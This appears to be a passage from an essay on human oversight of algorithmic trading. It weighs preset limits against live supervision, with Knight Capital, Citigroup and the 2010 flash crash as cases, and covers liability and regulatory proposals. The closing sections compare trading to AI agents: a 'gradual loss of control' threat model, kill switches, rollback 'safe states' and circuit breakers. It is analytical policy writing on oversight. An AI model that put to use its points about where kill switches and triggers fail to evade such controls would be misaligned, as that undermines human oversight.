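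No one may be fully responsible for a trading program if one person knows how it can fail and another accepts responsibility for it. Suppose a developer knows that a volatility estimate fails when the data feed slows down, and assumes that the trader will step in. The trader has accepted responsibility for the program but has never heard of the problem. Something similar happened at Knight Capital, where the chief executive signed a certificate about the firm's controls after its reviews had missed gaps in them.

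Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. Some critics of autonomous weapons want an operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning by commanders is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that people can keep control from a distance in space and time. They add that a planning procedure achieves little if the planner doesn't understand the system. A person who sets parameters can therefore have meaningful control, but only if she knows how the program will behave within them.

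### The case for setting limits in advance

A preset limit acts as fast as the program it restrains. At Knight, a position limit connected to the router would probably have stopped it long before the staff did. The person who set that limit would then have had more control over the outcome than anyone monitoring trading that morning.

People can think more carefully about limits when they set them in advance. A risk committee can take weeks over a limit, consult people who disagree, and test the number on past crises, while a trader in a falling market decides in seconds, often with a large loss on her own book. Hard blocks, which traders cannot override, also protect the firm from a trader's poor judgement. When a Citigroup trader overrode the soft warnings, hard blocks still stopped $248 billion of the mistaken order.

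Regulators can audit limits more easily than judgement. A limit has a value, a date and an owner. An investigator can also ask what a different limit would have done, but can't test a supervisor's hunch in the same way. Britain's FCA examined Citigroup's price threshold like this.

Aviation divides work in a similar way. When two aircraft come dangerously close, pilots follow the collision-avoidance system by default because they have no time to deliberate, though they can override it. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that before a pilot enters the cockpit, she must check, or have others check, that it will let her do her duty. If she skips the check and is later trapped by the system, she may be responsible for a resulting accident. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. On this view, a trading firm oversees its program mainly when it tests the controls and confirms that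 the kill switch works.

This is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every order. It is less convincing for whole markets, because the collision-avoidance systems on two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. Trading programs do not coordinate, and when they all try to reduce risk, they usually trade in the same direction.

### The case against

Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that error is inevitable when people must write a program's instructions before the trading day. Programmers have to guess how prices will move, how other traders will react, and how the program's own orders will affect the market. A simple program that works only in very predictable conditions earns little. A sophisticated one can handle more situations, but it can also misread data or rely on a wrong assumption.

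The objection applies to some limits more than others. A position limit stops any program that buys too much, whatever the reason, so Knight's managers did not need to foresee that a function they had stopped using in 2003 would start again. A check written for one known fault catches only that fault. But the person who sets a position limit can't know in advance whether stopping will be the right response. In 2010, many market-making programs paused as their owners intended, and their joint withdrawal probably deepened the fall in prices.

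A firm also sets its limits without knowing other firms' limits. Suppose ten firms supply liquidity in a stock, and their programs stop when the price has fallen 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%. Each time a firm leaves, the remaining selling pushes the price down by another percentage point. A 1% fall makes the first firm leave, which takes the fall to 2% and makes the second leave, and so on until all ten have left and the stock is down 11%. If the firm with the 2% limit had chosen 2.5%, the fall would have ended at 2%. Each limit is reasonable for the firm that set it, but nobody at any of the firms could have known that half a percentage point in one limit would decide whether the stock fell 2% or 11%.

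Charles Perrow's normal-accident theory holds that failures in such tightly linked systems are unavoidable. He adds that safety devices often make matters worse, because each one introduces new interactions. Min and Borch find this in the 2010 crash. Computers at the New York Stock Exchange fell behind by up to several seconds, and many programs flagged their data as unreliable and stopped. Traders' systems then redirected orders to Nasdaq, and the surge overwhelmed its systems too.

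Perrow's theory explains why such accidents happen better than it predicts how much harm they will do. Min and Borch cite studies that count about 14 small flash crashes on an average US trading day, but many of these pass largely unnoticed. The rival theory, that careful organisations can avoid disaster, is also limited here because researchers developed it mostly by studying public bodies such as air traffic control, which seldom face competitors or shareholders. A trading firm that sets tighter limits than its rivals may lose business to them.

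Replacing preset limits with a person who can use a kill switch would not solve the problem of traders withdrawing from the market together. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* (Svetlova, 2022) quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, that users of AI trading tools who are in doubt "may simultaneously pull their 'kill switches'". They might then wait for one another before switching back on.

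### Information, understanding and time

The two cases look different for a single firm and for the whole market.

| | One firm | The whole market |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Staff can see positions, orders and estimates, if their screens show them accurately | No firm can see when the others will stop; an exchange sees orders but not the limits behind them |
| Understanding | Good for a written formula, weaker for a program that learned its own strategy | Poor, even years after a crash |
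| Time | Weeks to choose a limit, seconds or minutes to act on an alert | Years to write exchange rules, almost none to agree on a joint response during a fall |

Within one firm, setting a limit in advance avoids the need to decide in real time, but staff must choose the limit without knowing future conditions. The Citigroup staff who raised the price threshold to 15% in March 2020 knew about that month's volatility, but could not know about a mistyped basket two years later. Live supervisors have current information but too little time to use it. Combining the two methods helps because a limit can hold the damage to an amount the firm can bear while a supervisor finds out what has happened, and the supervisor can notice when a limit no longer suits the market. This works only if someone understands the program, which is why programs that retrain themselves are harder to oversee than the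 Avellaneda and Stoikov formulas.

A supervisor's ability to intervene needs to be checked separately. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, a study of military systems, divides meaningful control into understanding, time and the capacity to intervene. Opacity reduces understanding, the volume and pace of decisions reduce the time available, and irreversible actions reduce the capacity to intervene. A trading supervisor may have enough understanding and time but still lack the capacity to intervene, because a kill switch cannot undo trades.

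Firms' limits fail as oversight of the whole market because each firm lacks the necessary information and understanding, and more time would not help any one firm much. Even outside observers with no orders to manage struggled to explain the 2010 flash crash. Chesterman (2020) recounts that suspicion first fell on a trader who had supposedly sold far too much Procter & Gamble stock by accident, and that the official explanation took five months. A supervisor deciding within a minute whether to keep buying could not have done better.

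Exchanges and regulators can see more than a single trading firm can. They also set parameters in advance, such as price bands and market-wide halts, but these apply to every firm at once, and exchanges and regulators can study years of crashes before changing them. The argument that setting parameters is meaningful oversight therefore applies to the market only where someone has set parameters for the market as a whole. Even then, the rules can interact badly, as the trading pauses in stocks and funds did in August 2015.

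### Who answers for the harm

A person who sets limits and answers for the results must face some consequence when the results are bad. American securities law mostly uses three standards to decide when someone is liable, and Yadav argues that automated trading weakens all three.

- **Intent.** For fraud or manipulation, the authorities must show that the trader meant to deceive or disrupt. A firm whose program makes an honest error had no such intent.
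- **Negligence.** The firm is liable if it failed to take reasonable care. But errors happen at careful firms too, and a small one can spread across exchanges within seconds, so investors may suffer large losses that no one is liable for.
- **Strict liability.** The firm is liable however careful it was, mostly for technical breaches. This looks like the natural answer to unavoidable error, but a firm cannot pay more than it has.

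Suppose a firm has $100 million, and its program has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage to other investors. The fault costs those investors an average of $2 million a year, so a safeguard that removes it for $500,000 a year is worth buying. But the firm can lose only $100 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it saves money by going without the safeguard. Yadav's central point is that trading firms can easily create risks larger than they could ever pay for. Her remedies concern supervision, compensation and the spread of errors between markets.

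Firms have a strong motive to prevent faults that hurt themselves. Knight lost far more from the trading than from the penalty. The motive is much weaker for losses that fall on others, such as the investors who found no buyers in 2010.

Those losses are also the hardest to blame on anyone. Svetlova notes that systemic risks can build up even if nobody misuses a technology and no program malfunctions. Ethical theories usually hold people responsible for outcomes based on their intention, knowledge and control. A firm whose program paused as planned did not intend a crash, could not see its own contribution, and could not have prevented the crash alone. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "faultless responsibility", and proposals for dealing with it range from blaming nobody to blaming everybody, neither of which helps a regulator decide whom to fine. It makes more sense to hold exchanges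 and regulators accountable for how firms' limits combine, since they, unlike individual firms, can demand the information.

### Precaution or confidential reports

Allen (2020), in *Driverless Finance*, wants regulators to act before harm occurs. She compares trading algorithms with driverless cars, which companies test extensively before selling. For her, precaution means leaning towards avoiding serious harm even when nobody can say how likely it is or what form it will take. It presumes that the benefits of regulation outweigh the costs, but doesn't require proof that an activity is safe. She proposes that regulators approve financial algorithms before firms use them, require every algorithm to allow for rare and severe events, and check that firms can correct their programs when risks appear. Allen says her article is not even-handed and is meant to balance a literature that dwells on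 the technology's benefits.

Approval in advance would have missed some of the worst failures. Knight's accident followed a mistake in installing the new code, so approving the code would not have prevented it. A regulator who examined programs one at a time would also have approved all ten firms in the invented market above, but one who collected all ten limits could have seen that they were close enough to set each other off. Allen's proposal is therefore most useful if regulators compare programs across firms, which would require much more staff and data than individual approvals. Programs that retrain every day would add to the work.

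The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues against more regulation. In its view, high-frequency trading has probably improved liquidity and lowered costs, and the market's structural problems have survived at least 40 years of attempts to fix them through regulation. New rules might also make firms treat regulators as opponents and hide their mistakes. Cato suggests that firms could instead report errors in how people and automated systems work together. A neutral body would receive the reports in confidence, remove the names and look for patterns. The proposal is based on a NASA system that collects such reports from aviation.

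Confidential reporting might have helped Knight, which had an earlier accident with leftover test data. Staff at another firm could have recognised the problem and passed on a better safeguard. A neutral body could also notice patterns that no single firm sees. But a firm whose program paused as designed on May 6, 2010, had no error to report, so confidential reporting does little about firms withdrawing at the same time unless they also report their ordinary stopping rules. It can coexist with binding limits, as it does in aviation.

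### Flash crashes in writing about AI

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the 2010 crash as a precedent for what he calls gradual loss of control. In this scenario, many AI systems spread through society and weaken it until some event sets off a catastrophe, without any single system seizing power. Chin observes that the market took years to move to automated trading and then collapsed in minutes. He acknowledges that the crash killed no one and did not end human autonomy.

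The flash crash is good evidence that many systems can cause harm together without any one of them going rogue, but poor evidence that people would be unable to recover. Futures prices had almost recovered within half an hour, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators then rewrote the rules. A society that had handed most of its work to AI might be unable to recover in this way, but the flash crash isn't evidence of that.

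Trading is also relevant to a more practical argument about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that a kill switch requires people to specify in advance which events should trigger it, which they often can't do for an agent working in unfamiliar situations. A rollback requires a "safe state" to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. The EU's AI Act nevertheless expects people to be able to halt high-risk systems safely. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act requires providers to design for oversight but does little to make the businesses using the systems carry it out.

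Trading firms can specify triggers more easily than the owners of an agent that writes software, sends emails and orders supplies. Positions, losses and message rates are numbers, and such an agent has no single comparable measure. If its owners rely on a manual switch instead, someone has to recognise the trouble first, which Knight's staff struggled to do.

The idea of a safe state needs more care than it usually gets, because what is safe for one trading firm can endanger the market. A firm that has cancelled its orders and sold its shares is safe, but if every firm does this at once, nobody is left to buy. Designers of AI agents that depend on one another could face the same problem if all the agents stop whenever they are unsure.

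A July 2026 opinion article on Advisor Perspectives, a site for financial advisers, distinguishes older trading programs, which follow rules that people wrote and can interpret, from AI, which chooses its own way to reach a goal. It recommends circuit breakers to give people time to step in, along with limits on borrowing and simulations that show how AI agents behave in a market. Readable rules make a single program easier to oversee, but they did not make the 2010 crash predictable, because the difficulty lay in how thousands of traders' rules combined. Circuit breakers give people enough time only if they last much longer than the five-second pause in futures trading during that crash.

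The comparison between trading and AI agents is weakest on structure. Orders for a company's shares must pass through a limited number of trading venues, and a single rule can stop them all at once. AI agents that act across the internet have no common gateway, so in this respect they are more like the currency market of October 2016, where trading continued elsewhere when one exchange paused.
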